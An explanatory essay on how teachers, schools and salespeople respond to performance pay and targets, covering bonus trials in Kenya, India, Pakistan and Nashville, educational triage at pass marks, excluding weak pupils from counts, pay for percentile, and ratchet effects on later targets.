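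In 1996, Chicago's school district began making low-scoring pupils repeat a year and putting low-scoring schools on probation. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, 71 elementary schools were on probation in the 1996–97 school year, and their teachers were extremely worried about losing their jobs. Scores on the district's test then rose substantially. Changes in who attended the schools might have contributed, so Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared the rise with Chicago's earlier trend and with results in other large Midwestern cities.

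Jacob concluded that the policy raised scores, but mainly through skills specific to the test and through greater effort by pupils. Scores on the state's own exam, which carried no penalty, did not rise by a comparable amount. Teachers also gave less attention to science and social studies, which did not count. Pupils who might have to repeat a year had good reason to answer every question on the district's test but not on the state's, so some of the gap between the tests could exist even if no teacher had drilled pupils for the test.

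Chicago used sanctions rather than bonuses, so we can't use the size of the effect there to estimate how much a bonus would inflate scores. A Chicago teacher whose pupils did badly could fear for her job, while a teacher who misses a bonus still has her salary. The Chicago policy also threatened the pupils, which a pay plan for teachers does not do. But the test samples the subject in the same way whether teachers want a bonus or fear dismissal, so they can inflate scores in the same ways, and researchers can use a second test to detect the inflation in both cases.

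### Kenya: prizes for exam results

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer ran a trial of this kind in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. A Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers at 50 schools chosen at random from 100 with below-average scores. The prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth $26 to a suit worth $51, or between 21% and 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary. Schools won by having the best average scores on the district's exams or by improving the most, and 24 of the 50 could win.

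The charity designed its scoring to deter gaming. To discourage schools from letting weak pupils drop out, it counted every pupil enrolled at the start. Those who missed the exam received 15 points out of 100 in most subjects, less than they would probably get by guessing, and zero in English. It ignored anyone who enrolled later, to stop schools from recruiting good pupils for the exam.

To check what pupils had learned, the charity also gave them exams that did not affect the prizes. The table gives the difference between schools with prizes and schools without them:

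| | First year | Second year | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.13 SD | +0.22 SD | +0.03 SD |
| Share of pupils who sat the district exam | +6.4 points | +7.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Score on the district exam | +0.05 SD | +0.14 SD | +0.08 SD |
| Score on the unrewarded exam | +0.05 SD | −0.02 SD | No comparable figure |

Teachers did what the formula rewarded, and did more of it after they had seen the first prizes awarded. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam. A pupil who stayed away was given an average of about 13 points over the seven subjects, while those who took the exam averaged 38, so each extra pupil who sat it added about 25 points, or 2.06 SD. The share of pupils sitting the exam rose by 7 percentage points, which raised the average by 0.07 × 2.06, or 0.144 SD. Higher marks among the 59%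 who took the exam added 0.59 × 0.136, or 0.080 SD. Together, these come to 0.224 SD, close to the measured gain of 0.215.

The penalty for missing the exam was meant to keep pupils in school, but the dropout rate did not change. A teacher could avoid the penalty by preventing a pupil from dropping out or by getting an enrolled pupil to sit the exam. The second is much easier, and someone reading the formula could have predicted this. Sitting the exam may still have helped the pupils, since it was practice for the national exam that decides who gets into secondary school.

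Teachers also held more exam preparation sessions outside school hours and during vacations. They were no more likely to be at school, and about one in five was absent on a typical day. In India, paying teachers for attendance itself has raised attendance. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had assigned more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils at the other schools.

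Some of the higher marks seem to have come from exam technique. The unrewarded English exam in the second year included 74 harder questions, four of them multiple choice and 70 fill-in-the-blank. Pupils at the prize schools were 3.6 percentage points more likely to answer the multiple-choice questions correctly. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, the difference was 2.2 points, which Glewwe and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. This fits the advice Kenyan teachers gave in preparation sessions never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, although four questions are limited evidence.

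The evidence that pupils learned nothing more general is weaker than it may seem. The second-year effects on the two exams, 0.14 and −0.02 SD, are so imprecisely estimated that the difference between them is not statistically significant. After the prizes ended, exam attendance fell back at once, as one would expect. Exam scores fell only partway, but the margin of error is so wide that pupils may have kept all their gains or lost them all.

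### India: gains without a bonus

Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman got more encouraging results in rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers there earned a cash bonus that rose linearly with their pupils' average improvement in math and language scores above a minimum. The bonuses averaged about 3% of a year's salary, or about 36% of a month's, which made them about as large relative to pay as the Kenyan prizes. After two years, pupils at these schools were 0.27 SD ahead in math and 0.17 SD ahead in language.

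As in Kenya, the Indian teachers held more preparation sessions but did not attend school more often. But Glewwe and colleagues note that the pupils also improved in subjects that carried no bonus, and on questions in an unfamiliar format, which the researchers designed to test understanding. If teachers had simply taken time from the subjects without a bonus, scores in those subjects should have fallen. Better reading and arithmetic may have helped pupils in other lessons. Holmström and Milgrom's model allows for two kinds of teaching to help each other.

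The two trials' results may differ partly because of their unrewarded tests. In the first year, Kenya's unrewarded exam was multiple choice, like the district exam, and the effects on the two exams were almost equal, though both were small. In the second year, it consisted mostly of fill-in questions, so learning to guess was of little use. Some of the questions in India's unrewarded subjects were multiple choice, and pupils could have used techniques from their preparation sessions to answer them. Glewwe and his coauthors therefore thought it too early to say that the Indian pupils had learned more.

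The difficulty of the rewarded exams may also have mattered. Kenya's district exams were very hard for most pupils. The average mark was 38 out of 100, and guessing alone would earn about 25 in most subjects. With a class that far behind, a teacher may raise marks more in a few months by teaching exam technique than by teaching the syllabus.

A short program gives teachers another reason to choose quick methods. The Kenyan charity first offered prizes for one year and then added a second. A teacher who expects only one more prize gains nothing from an explanation of fractions that will help her pupils two years later. Glewwe and his coauthors think a permanent program might have encouraged longer-lasting improvements, although Kenyan teachers often change schools and might not have stayed to collect the reward. The Indian results above also come from the first two years, so program length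 explains the difference between the countries only if Indian teachers expected their bonuses to continue.

The two trials may have done little harm because teachers were making little effort before they began. Kenyan teachers who were at school often arrived late to class or sat in the staff room during lessons. They could add preparation sessions without cutting anything else, and no unrewarded result clearly fell. But low initial effort doesn't explain why Indian pupils gained more, since teachers' attendance did not improve in either country.

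The rewards also differed in that a Kenyan teacher's prize depended on the whole school's average, which one teacher could change only a little. Glewwe and his coauthors suggest that weak, shared rewards may encourage low-effort ways of raising the score, while strong rewards for each teacher's own results may make better teaching worthwhile. They cite two studies by Victor Lavy in Israel that are consistent with this. A program that rewarded whole schools raised test scores but not performance on the high school matriculation exams. A later one, with much larger prizes for individual teachers, raised weaker pupils' pass rate on those exams by 7 to 18 percentage points. These explanations are only plausible, because India and Kenya differed in all these ways at once and in others, such as how well teachers had been trained.

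### What happened to Israeli pupils as adults

A second test measures only what pupils know soon after the lessons. *Teachers' Pay for Performance in the Long-Run* follows pupils from an Israeli pay experiment into adulthood. By the ages of 28 to 30, those whose teachers were offered performance pay had completed, on average, a quarter of a year more university education than the comparison group. At first they were less likely to be working and earned less, because more of them were still studying, but later they earned more.

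Much of the benefit came through better matriculation results, which help pupils get into university whether or not they know more, so it could have lasted that long even if the teachers had only taught exam technique. As Glewwe and his coauthors point out about Kenya, when places are limited, a pupil who gets in on exam technique takes someone else's place. The Israeli study is good evidence that the bonuses helped the pupils whose teachers could earn them, but weaker evidence that the country gained as much as those pupils did.

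### Pakistan: test scores or the manager's opinion

Schools could avoid rewarding test scores directly by having managers rate teachers. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) compared the two methods at 234 schools in a large private chain in Pakistan. In the comparison schools, every teacher got a 5% raise. In the rest, raises ranged from nothing to 10% depending on a teacher's rank within the school, which was based on pupils' progress on tests in some schools and on the manager's rating in others. The average salary was about $17,000, adjusted for Pakistani prices, so the top-ranked tenth of teachers got about $850 a year more than they would have with the standard raise.

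Andrabi and Brown measured each pupil's progress against only those who had started at the same level. A pupil who started in the middle of the school chain's rankings and finished ahead of 60% of the others who started there scored 60, and a teacher's score was the average of her pupils' scores. A teacher with a weak class therefore had a fair chance of a high raise.

Both kinds of raise increased pupils' test scores by about 0.09 SD, which is typical of teacher incentive pay in earlier studies. Some of the raises depended on scores on Andrabi and Brown's final test, but that test included two kinds of question that never appeared on the chain's own exams, some from the previous year's syllabus and some from international exams. Pupils gained at least as much on those questions as on the rest, so they had probably learned the subjects and not just the expected questions.

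Teachers' behavior in the classroom differed more. The researchers filmed 6,800 hours of lessons and measured how much time went to practice tests, exam tips and talks about the importance of doing well. Teachers with the flat raise spent 0.14 minutes of each 20-minute observation on these activities. Those paid by test scores spent 0.76 minutes, about five times as long but still less than 4% of class time. They also shouted at pupils more and gave them less say in lessons.

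Andrabi and Brown also asked pupils about things the tests did not cover, such as whether they enjoyed learning. Pupils were less likely to say they enjoyed learning, and more likely to want to change schools, when their teachers' pay depended on test scores than when it depended on the manager's rating. The difference in wanting to change schools is statistically strong, but the difference in enjoying learning is borderline. Pupils' answers about ethical behavior, curiosity and interest in the wider world did not clearly differ. An index combining these answers was 0.05 SD lower under test-based pay than under manager-rated pay, and neither group differed significantly from the schools with flat raises. Only about 39 schools had test-based raises and about 39 had flat raises, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The results fit the multitask problem, but the harm they show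 is small.

Managers seem to have achieved the same test gains without the side effects because they rewarded several things at once, but the results depended on the manager. Managers wrote down goals for each teacher every year, and they had done so before anyone knew which schools would get which raises. Where managers emphasized test scores in these goals and then controlled the raises, pupils' scores rose but their answers on love of learning and similar questions got worse. Among the worst fifth of managers, Andrabi and Brown could not rule out that the raises had no effect. Predicting how teachers will respond to a manager's rating therefore requires knowing what that manager cares about, which may not be in the contract.

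Other employers may not get such good results from managers' ratings. The managers in this chain observed each teacher nearly five times a year, about twice as often as American principals do. When teachers believed their manager could not judge their work accurately, they worked fewer hours and their pupils scored lower.

*Hierarchy and Performance Pay* describes a more recent trial that made a similar comparison among government farm advisers in Punjab, Pakistan. Advisers did more work whether their bonuses depended on digital records of their activity or on their supervisors' decisions. Under the digital measure, they mainly made repeat visits to the same farmers. These visits added to the count as first visits did, but probably helped less because the farmers had already heard the advice. When supervisors allocated the bonuses under light oversight, advisers arranged more training sessions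 for farmers.

### Nashville: large bonuses and almost no response

The largest rewards in these trials had the least effect. *Experimental Evidence from the Project on Incentives in Teaching* (Springer, Ballou and colleagues, 2012) reports on a trial in Nashville, Tennessee, that ran for three school years from 2006 to 2009. Middle school math teachers could earn bonuses of up to $15,000 a year if their pupils made unusually large gains on the state test (National Center on Performance Incentives, *POINT Experiment*). Nearly 300 teachers volunteered, about 70% of the middle school math teachers in the city's public schools (Vanderbilt University, 2010).

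Overall, pupils whose teachers could earn a bonus did no better than the others. Education Week (2010) reports two small gains among fifth-graders, in the second and third years, and none in grades six to eight. Anyone reading the contract would have expected higher scores on the rewarded test, whether from better teaching or from drilling. Those scores hardly moved, so there was little inflation to detect with a second test.

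It is not clear why. The participants did not describe their goals as out of reach, though a bonus for unusually large gains may seem so to an average teacher. They may not have known how to raise scores further. The trial deliberately offered money without training or other support, and Matthew Springer, who led it, presented the result as a finding about bonuses alone. Federal law already put American schools under pressure to raise test scores by imposing sanctions on those that did badly. Teachers who had been preparing pupils for the state test for years may have had few easy gains left, unlike the Kenyan teachers, who could start by getting more pupils to sit the exam.

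A later American trial gave bonuses to teams of teachers. Vanderbilt University's *Team incentives alone do not boost student performance* (2013) reports that scores did not rise in any subject in either year of the trial, and that teachers with and without the bonuses described their teaching similarly. Springer and his colleagues thought two years might have been too short.

Barrera-Osorio and Raju (2018), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied yearly cash bonuses at the 600 public primary schools in Punjab, Pakistan, with the lowest average exam scores. The bonuses depended on enrollment, the share of pupils who sat the exam, and scores. By the third year, enrollment had risen and so had exam attendance, as in Kenya, but scores had not.

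## Pass marks and exclusions: which pupils get attention and which are counted

Most of the teachers in the last section's trials earned more when their pupils' average score rose, so a mark gained by any pupil was worth about the same to them. American accountability rules often count only the share of pupils who reach a pass mark. The best known is the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law signed in January 2002. A pass mark is a threshold, like the profit level at which an executive's bonus begins, but each pupil reaches or misses it separately. Schools therefore have a reason to choose which pupils to help, and sometimes which to count.

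### What extra lessons are worth to the school

Suppose a school earns a reward for each pupil who scores at least 57 on a test. A class has ten pupils, whose expected scores run from 30 to 84. Luck on the day moves each score up or down, with a standard deviation of 6 marks. The teacher has time to give one pupil extra lessons, which would raise any pupil's expected score by 6 marks. For a pupil with an expected score of $m$, the lessons raise the chance of passing by

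$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+6-57}{6}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-57}{6}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$.

| Expected score | Chance of passing | Chance with extra lessons | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 36 | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| 42 | 1% | 7% | 6 |
| 48 | 7% | 31% | 24 |
| 54 | 31% | 69% | 38 |
| 60 | 69% | 93% | 24 |
| 66 | 93% | 99% | 6 |
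| 72 | 99% | 100% | 1 |
| 78 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 84 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Giving the lessons to the pupil on 54 is worth about six times as much to the school as giving them to the pupil on 42, and giving them to the pupil on 36 is worth almost nothing. If the reward depended on the average score, the school would gain the same from any of the ten pupils, because 6 more marks for one pupil raises the average by 0.6. If the pass mark were 69, the school would gain most by giving the lessons to the pupil on 66.

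Researchers call this educational triage, after the way medics sort casualties. The example assumes that a teacher can direct help to individual pupils and that the help benefits them all equally. But explaining fractions better to the whole class helps the weak pupils too, whether or not the school gains from it. Future targets also matter. No Child Left Behind required every pupil to reach the pass mark by 2014, so a school that ignored its weakest pupils made that target harder to meet.

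### Who gained in Chicago and elsewhere

In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) examined whether Chicago teachers focused on pupils near the pass mark after the district's 1996 reforms, which put low-scoring schools on probation, and again after No Child Left Behind. They compared pupils who took a test once it counted with earlier pupils with similar starting scores. Under both reforms, pupils in the middle of the range made noteworthy gains in reading and math. The weakest pupils did not gain, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The pass mark varied in difficulty by grade and year, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention to whichever pupils were near it.

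This is what a reader of the rule would have predicted. The stake was a sanction on the school, not teachers' pay.

Several other studies found no such pattern. Matthew Springer, who later led the Nashville bonus trial, studied math scores in one state from 2002 to 2005, using fall and spring tests that covered more than 90% of its pupils. He explains in Vanderbilt University's *Study finds schools don't target nearly proficient students* (2007) that triage should have produced the largest gains near the pass mark and smaller ones toward both ends, but that the actual gains were distributed differently. Ladd and Lauen (2009) found little or no evidence in ten years of North Carolina data that schools ignored pupils far below the mark. Ballou and Springer's *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?* (2017) used the fact that grades began to count at different times, and also found no general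 sign that weak pupils lost out to those near the mark.

Texas schools seem to have aimed math teaching at particular pupils while also making broad changes that helped very low achievers, according to a study by the economist Randall Reback, summarized in Eduwonkette's *Madame Secretary Demands Triage, Randy Reback Delivers* (2008). The pupils targeted in math tended to do worse in reading, so the targeting also had a downside for them.

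Lauen and Gaddis (2012), in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. A school where nearly everyone passes has few weak pupils to neglect. North Carolina's pass marks were low until the state raised them in math in 2006 and in reading in 2008. The share of pupils who passed fell from 89% to 64% in math and from 88% to 59% in reading. Most of the ten years that Ladd and Lauen studied probably came before these changes.

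Lauen and Gaddis estimated how much more pupils scored in years after their school had missed its federal target, and how that effect changed after the pass mark rose. In math, the effect grew by 0.216 standard deviations (SD) for pupils near the pass mark, about 0.15 SD for those well below it and about 0.1 SD for those well above it. In reading, pupils near the mark gained more than the strongest pupils, but not clearly more than the weakest.

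By this estimate, the weakest pupils improved, but less than those near the mark. North Carolina also rescaled each test in the year it raised the pass mark, which may have affected the comparison. The explanation is still sensible, and anyone forecasting triage therefore needs to know the distribution of pupils' scores as well as the rule. A school district has those scores before it sets a pass mark.

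### Removing weak pupils from the count

The class of ten has an expected pass rate of 50%. The school gains most by excluding the pupil on 30, whom a teacher has least reason to help. If the school can stop that pupil from counting, the expected rate rises to five passes out of nine, or nearly 56%. The best use of the extra lessons raises it by only 3.8 points. Exclusion also works when the reward depends on the average score. The average would rise from 57 to 60, as much as five sets of extra lessons would achieve.

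Florida introduced a new state test in the 1996–97 school year and used it to identify low-performing schools. Pupils in most disability categories did not count toward their school's result. Figlio and Getzler followed pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large counties from 1991 to 1999 (*Accountability, Ability and Disability*, 2002). The share of pupils in exempt categories rose from 7.3% to 10.8%, but part of the rise came before the test.

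The timing of individual reclassifications is better evidence. After the test began, pupils became significantly more likely to enter an exempt category at only one step in elementary school, the move from third to fourth grade. Fourth grade was the first in which scores had consequences for the school. All of the increase came from pupils poor enough to qualify for free school lunches, who tend to score lower. Schools with many poor pupils were the most likely to reclassify low achievers.

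*How School Administrators Cheat the Accountability Rules* (2003), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, repeats Figlio and Getzler's headline estimate that the test made pupils 5.6 percentage points more likely to be classified as exempt. This is probably too high. It comes from a model that does not account for trends over time, and it is larger than the entire 3.5-point rise in the raw figures. When Figlio and Getzler accounted for trends, the estimated effect on richer pupils fell considerably, but the gap between poor and richer pupils hardly changed.

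In Texas, many pupils in special education took the state test in 1997–98 without their scores counting toward their school's rating. The next year the scores began to count, and schools exempted 50% of these pupils from the test, up from 37.5%, Education Week reported in 2000. The economists Julie Cullen and Reback used the rating system's cutoffs, where a small change in results could bring a better rating, and found that schools responded by changing which pupils took the test.

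Schools have other reasons to classify pupils as disabled. An earlier study by Cullen found that funding rules could explain nearly 40% of the growth in disability rates in Texas. Funding is a less likely explanation in Florida, which made no major change to its special education financing during the study period.

The stakes in both states were ratings and sanctions. According to Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, Texas newspapers printed school ratings across full pages, and a low rating led to an evaluation that could end in layoffs or closure. They found that schools at risk of the lowest rating raised their pupils' scores, and that those pupils later went further in education and earned more. At schools under pressure to win a higher rating, pupils saw no overall benefit, and low-scoring pupils ended up with less education and lower earnings.

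Exclusion was easy to foresee, because the rules list who does not count. In 1999, a Virginia school superintendent pointed out that the state's exam system made it "to the school's advantage to drop slow learners". To remove that incentive, the Kenyan charity in the last section counted every pupil enrolled at the start. It was harder to foresee which exemption schools would use. *Vouchers, Responses, and the Test-Taking Population* (Chakrabarti 2011) examines a later Florida program that threatened failing schools with the loss of pupils through vouchers. The threatened schools moved pupils into an exempt category for those with limited English, but Chakrabarti found no sign that they used the exempt disability categories. She no longer found the reclassification after a 2002 rule change made the English exemption less valuable.

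No Child Left Behind counted disabled pupils in schools' results and required them, as a separate group, to reach the same pass rate as other pupils. Figlio and Getzler predicted that this would change the gaming rather than end it. A school could now gain by classifying a fairly strong pupil with mild dyslexia as disabled, because she would raise that group's pass rate.

### Suspensions and school lunches

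A school can also leave a pupil out of the count by making sure she is absent on test day. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), David Figlio examined incidents in Florida for which schools had suspended two pupils. Schools gave the lower-scoring pupil a longer suspension all year, but the gap grew substantially around the test, and only in the grades that took it. Because he compared pupils involved in the same incident, it is unlikely that the gap grew because weak pupils were behaving worse at that time of year.

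In an earlier paper, which Figlio and Getzler cite, Figlio found that schools suspended low-scoring pupils less often and for shorter periods in the weeks before the test, the "cram period", presumably to keep them in lessons. Shorter suspensions before the test and longer ones during it both make sense, because a weak pupil's attendance helps the school while there is still time to teach her but may hurt it on the day of the test. Someone reading the rule could have predicted the longer suspensions at test time, but only if they realised that discipline affects who takes a test. The stake was again the school's standing with the state.

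Figlio and Joshua Winicki studied school meals in Virginia, where schools faced sanctions for low pass rates. Schools under threat changed their menus during testing periods, serving substantially more of the nutrients that clinical studies have linked to better short-term mental performance. Probably no one reading the accountability rule would have predicted this, since a forecast in Baker's model depends on a list of possible actions and few people would have included menu changes.

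The richer lunches probably did pupils no harm. They count as gaming because the schools served them at test time, when they could raise scores without pupils having learned more. Serving them all year might have helped pupils learn.

### Pay for percentile

In a scheme called pay for percentile, which Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, proposed, every pupil's progress counts and there is no pass mark. At the start of the year, the education authority puts each pupil in a comparison set with pupils at other schools who have similar past scores. At the end, it ranks the pupils within each set. If $n_i$ is the number of pupils in pupil $i$'s comparison set and $w_i$ is the number of them she beats, her teacher's bonus is

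$$b\sum_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}.$$

With $b$ at $100, a pupil who beats 60% of her comparison set earns her teacher $60.

In the class of ten, the pupil on 30 now competes with others who also started on 30. Without extra help she beats half of them on average. If she gets the extra lessons and they don't, she beats 76%, which adds $26 to the bonus. Giving the lessons to the pupil on 54 or the pupil on 84 adds the same amount. If the bonus includes everyone enrolled at the start and counts an absent pupil as zero, leaving out a weak pupil can't raise it.

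Ranks also let the authority use a completely new test each year, because scores don't need to be comparable from one year to the next. Teachers then can't drill last year's questions, which was a main source of score inflation. To measure whether pupils are improving over the years, the authority can give a separate test that doesn't affect pay. However, general exam technique, such as guessing, still raises a pupil's rank.

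Barlevy and Neal show that the scheme can lead teachers to put in the best amount of effort for society and divide it well among pupils, but only under certain conditions. Competition is fairest when teachers have similar resources. A teacher without textbooks may compete against teachers who have them, and matching pupils on past scores doesn't fully correct for that.

### Trials in China, Uganda and Tanzania

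*Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2016) tested pay for percentile in a randomized trial with teachers at 216 schools in western China. Some teachers earned pay for percentile, some earned bonuses based on their class's average score, and others earned bonuses based on their class's average gain over the year. Pay for percentile produced the best results, and pupils across the range within a class gained. This is evidence that teachers respond to fairly fine details of a pay formula. But neither of the simpler schemes used a pass mark, so the trial did not show how much better pay for percentile is than a rule that encourages triage.

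In rural Uganda, some schools encourage weak pupils to drop out before the exam at the end of primary school, because poor results bring unwelcome attention from the authorities. Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues offered sixth-grade math teachers pay for percentile (*Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools*, 2022). Two school years later, 60% of their pupils were still attending, compared with 56% at schools without the bonuses. The improvement came mainly from schools that had math textbooks, where pupils advanced enough to use the books also learned more math. Schools without books showed little sign of any benefit, although teachers there reported a similar increase in effort.

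*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared pay for percentile in Tanzania with a simpler scheme that paid teachers a bonus for each pupil who reached any of several skill levels. Both raised test scores, and the simpler scheme was at least as effective, despite the theoretical advantages of pay for percentile.

The class of ten helps explain why several pass marks can work well. Suppose the school earns a reward each time a pupil reaches 33, 45, 57, 69 or 81. Extra lessons for any of the nine weaker pupils would add between 0.44 and 0.51 of a reward on average, because almost everyone has a pass mark within reach. Extra lessons for the pupil on 84 would add much less, at 0.25. Teachers may also find a list of skills easier to act on than a contest against pupils they have never met.

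## Targets set from past results: holding back to keep the target low

Many targets, unlike the school pass marks in the last section, depend on past results. This can lead people to hold back so that their next target stays low. This ratchet effect can arise even under a pay schedule with no steps.

### What one more sale does to later targets

Suppose a salesperson earns 10% of everything she sells above her annual target, and her employer adds 60% of any surplus to the next target. An extra sale of $100,000 earns her $10,000 this year but raises next year's target by $60,000, which costs her $6,000 in commission. If she leaves after next year, the sale earns her $4,000 overall, so she will skip it if she wants more than that for the extra work.

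Let $b$ be the commission rate, $\lambda$ the share of a surplus that goes into the next target, and $\delta$ the value to her now of a dollar next year. One more dollar of sales is worth

$$b - \delta\lambda b = b(1-\delta\lambda).$$

If $c$ is the least she would accept for the effort of selling that dollar, she makes the sale under a fixed target whenever $c$ is below $b$. Under the ratchet, she gives up the sales for which

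$$b(1-\delta\lambda) < c < b .$$

*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) uses a similar model that follows Weitzman's 1980 model.

The loss grows if she stays longer. Suppose the employer closes 60% of the gap between target and result every year, in either direction, and her other sales do not change:

| Year | Change in that year's target | Change in that year's commission | Total gain so far |
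|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | +$10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | +$60,000 | −$6,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | +$24,000 | −$2,400 | $1,600 |
| 4 | +$9,600 | −$960 | $640 |

Over a long career, her later targets rise by a total of $100,000, the same amount she sold, so her only gain is getting the money sooner.

The incentive to hold back is stronger under a lump-sum bonus. Once a salesperson has earned the bonus, another sale pays her nothing more this year but raises her next target, so making it leaves her worse off even if it takes no effort. She does better to delay the sale until the next period, as some salespeople do for other reasons.

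### Slowing down late in a good year

In *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, Bouwens and Kroos (2011) found that retail store managers whose targets depended on the previous year's sales reduced their sales activity in the fourth quarter if they were doing well after three. Managers who held back in this way were more likely to beat the next year's target than those who did not.

Chance can produce a similar pattern. A store that normally sells $1 million a quarter might have three lucky quarters at $1.1 million. If its luck then runs out, sales fall by 9% in the fourth quarter, even though the manager is working as hard as before. The weaker quarter also keeps the next target down, so the store is more likely to beat it even if nobody planned the slowdown. A better test compares people who are equally far ahead of target but expect their targets to rise by different amounts.

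Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill compared managers of banks in one cooperative, where each bank's own board set the manager's targets. According to Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect*, boards added about 60% of a profit surplus to the next target where trust between board and manager was low, and about 27% where it was high. Among managers who had already met the year's target, performance in the next quarter was 87% of the previous quarter's level under low trust and 102% under high trust. Any good luck that helped managers meet the target should fade equally in both groups, so the gap between them is better evidence of holding back than the slowdown alone. However, boards may have placed more trust in managers who would have kept working anyway.

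A manager with a profit target can also hold back through accounting. If her target is $10 million and actual profit is $12 million, she can overestimate bad debts by $2 million, report $10 million and save the rest for next year. Leone and Rock (2002), in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting*, examine the link between rising budgets and discretionary accruals like this one. Healy's theory predicts the same entries when profit is above a bonus cap, so we can't tell from low accruals in a good year which motive a manager had.

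### A drinks company that changed its rule

Bojilov and colleagues studied CCU, the largest drinks producer in Chile, where about half of a salesperson's pay depended on monthly sales relative to a goal. Until August 2016, supervisors in the big cities set these goals as they saw fit. The company then moved their staff, about 320 salespeople, to a public formula that other staff already had:

$$\text{goal}_t = 0.25\,s_{t-1} + 0.15\,s_{t-2} + 0.10\,s_{t-3} + 0.50\,s_{t-12},$$

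where $s_{t-1}$ is last month's sales and $s_{t-12}$ is sales in the same month a year earlier.

The researchers used the 2015 records to estimate how much each supervisor raised goals after a good month. On average, beating a goal by 10% raised the next one by 6.2%, but most supervisors raised it by between 1% and 10%. The incentive to hold back therefore varied widely among salespeople with the same pay plan, and predicting it required knowing the supervisor.

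Sales rose most after the change among those with the harshest supervisors, as expected if the ratchet had been holding sales down. The increase was about 19% larger for each standard deviation of extra harshness. Staff who had worked under the formula all along showed no such pattern. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that removing supervisors' ratcheting completely would raise sales by 34% to 39%. They treat this as an upper limit because no employer can credibly promise to ignore past results forever.

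The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. When the researchers sorted supervisors into four groups, sales under the harshest group roughly doubled or more relative to those under the mildest, an increase that is hard to attribute to effort alone. Before the change, salespeople who moved to a harsher supervisor did not clearly sell less, though there were too few moves for a precise estimate.

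The new formula still had a ratchet. Its weights add up to one, so an extra sale adds its full amount to later goals within a year. In 2017, union leaders complained that the company's way of setting goals acted as a "brake on sales". Daily records from 2017 to 2019 show that sales were 11.8% lower when a salesperson had reached 90% to 100% of the monthly goal than when she was below 80%, and 27% lower once she had passed 120%. The ratchet may not explain all of this drop, because shops that stock up early in the month need less later, and commission stopped rising at 125% of the goal.

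### Schools judged on their pupils' earlier scores

North Carolina gave schools a bonus if their pupils improved enough on their earlier scores. A school that taught fourth grade well therefore raised its fifth-grade target. Some of what pupils learn in fourth grade helps them in fifth, so the school had reason to hold back only if the target rose by more than this lasting gain.

*The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (Macartney, 2016) compares schools that end at different grades. A school that ends at fifth grade will never face a sixth-grade target for those pupils, but one that continues to eighth grade will. If schools hold back to keep later targets low, the school that ends at fifth grade should make more effort in that grade. Macartney found compelling evidence of this after allowing for other differences between the schools. Luck is an unlikely explanation because it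 should not depend on a school's final grade.

The effect seems to be small. Early estimates from the North Carolina data suggest that removing the ratchet would have raised fifth-grade scores at schools ending in that grade by about 0.05 standard deviations (SD). In the same model, scores would have been 1.25 SD lower without the whole accountability scheme. That difference is several times the gain in any of the teacher bonus trials covered earlier, so both figures are somewhat suspect.

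### Warehouse workers who did not hold back

The best contrary evidence comes from randomized trials. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports two at a firm that paid warehouse staff a bonus based on their speed relative to a target rate. In the first, with 1,294 new workers, some had target rates that depended on how fast they had been working. The researchers' model predicted that fully rational workers would slow down by at least 5.5%. These workers slowed by 0.1%, which is not distinguishable from zero. In the second trial, which lasted ten months to give workers more time to learn, the reduction was 1.0%.

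The workers did care about money, since they had sped up by 12.5% when the firm first added bonuses with fixed target rates to their hourly wages. Most seem to have missed how their speed affected their later pay. In an online version of the task, only 19% mentioned it when describing the best way to work. When Abeler and colleagues simplified the scheme, 44% mentioned it, and workers held back about as much as the model predicted. Those who noticed the ratchet online had also reacted more to it in the warehouse.

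Tree planters reacted much more strongly when the ratchet was explicit. In field experiments described by Bojilov and colleagues, employers told planters that after a few days they would raise the piece rate if productivity was low or cut it if earnings were too high. The planters reduced their effort by around 20%. The Chilean salespeople also had years to learn how their goals moved, and those without higher education responded as much as the rest. A forecast based on the pay formula would have been roughly right about the salespeople but badly wrong about the warehouse.

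### When managers negotiate their targets

An employer can also ask people what they expect to achieve and negotiate a target. Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that managers then understate what they can do, and that their superiors expect this and demand too much. The company needs an honest estimate to plan production, but no one has a reason to give one.

At one drinks company, a regional head of sales forecast low demand so that he could easily beat the forecast. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season. At another company, budget talks ran from May to November, and the units that argued most convincingly that they could not meet their plans tended to get easier ones. Over five years, that company always met its profit target, but its revenue and expenses were at least 10% away from plan every time. It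 often made up the difference by cutting research and investment. These cases illustrate how the gaming works but are not evidence of how common it is.

Jensen proposes removing the target from the pay formula. If a manager earns 1% of her unit's profit, she gets $120,000 on a profit of $12 million whether the budget was $9 million or $13 million, so she loses nothing by forecasting honestly. The company can keep its budgets for planning, but promotions must not depend on meeting them either.

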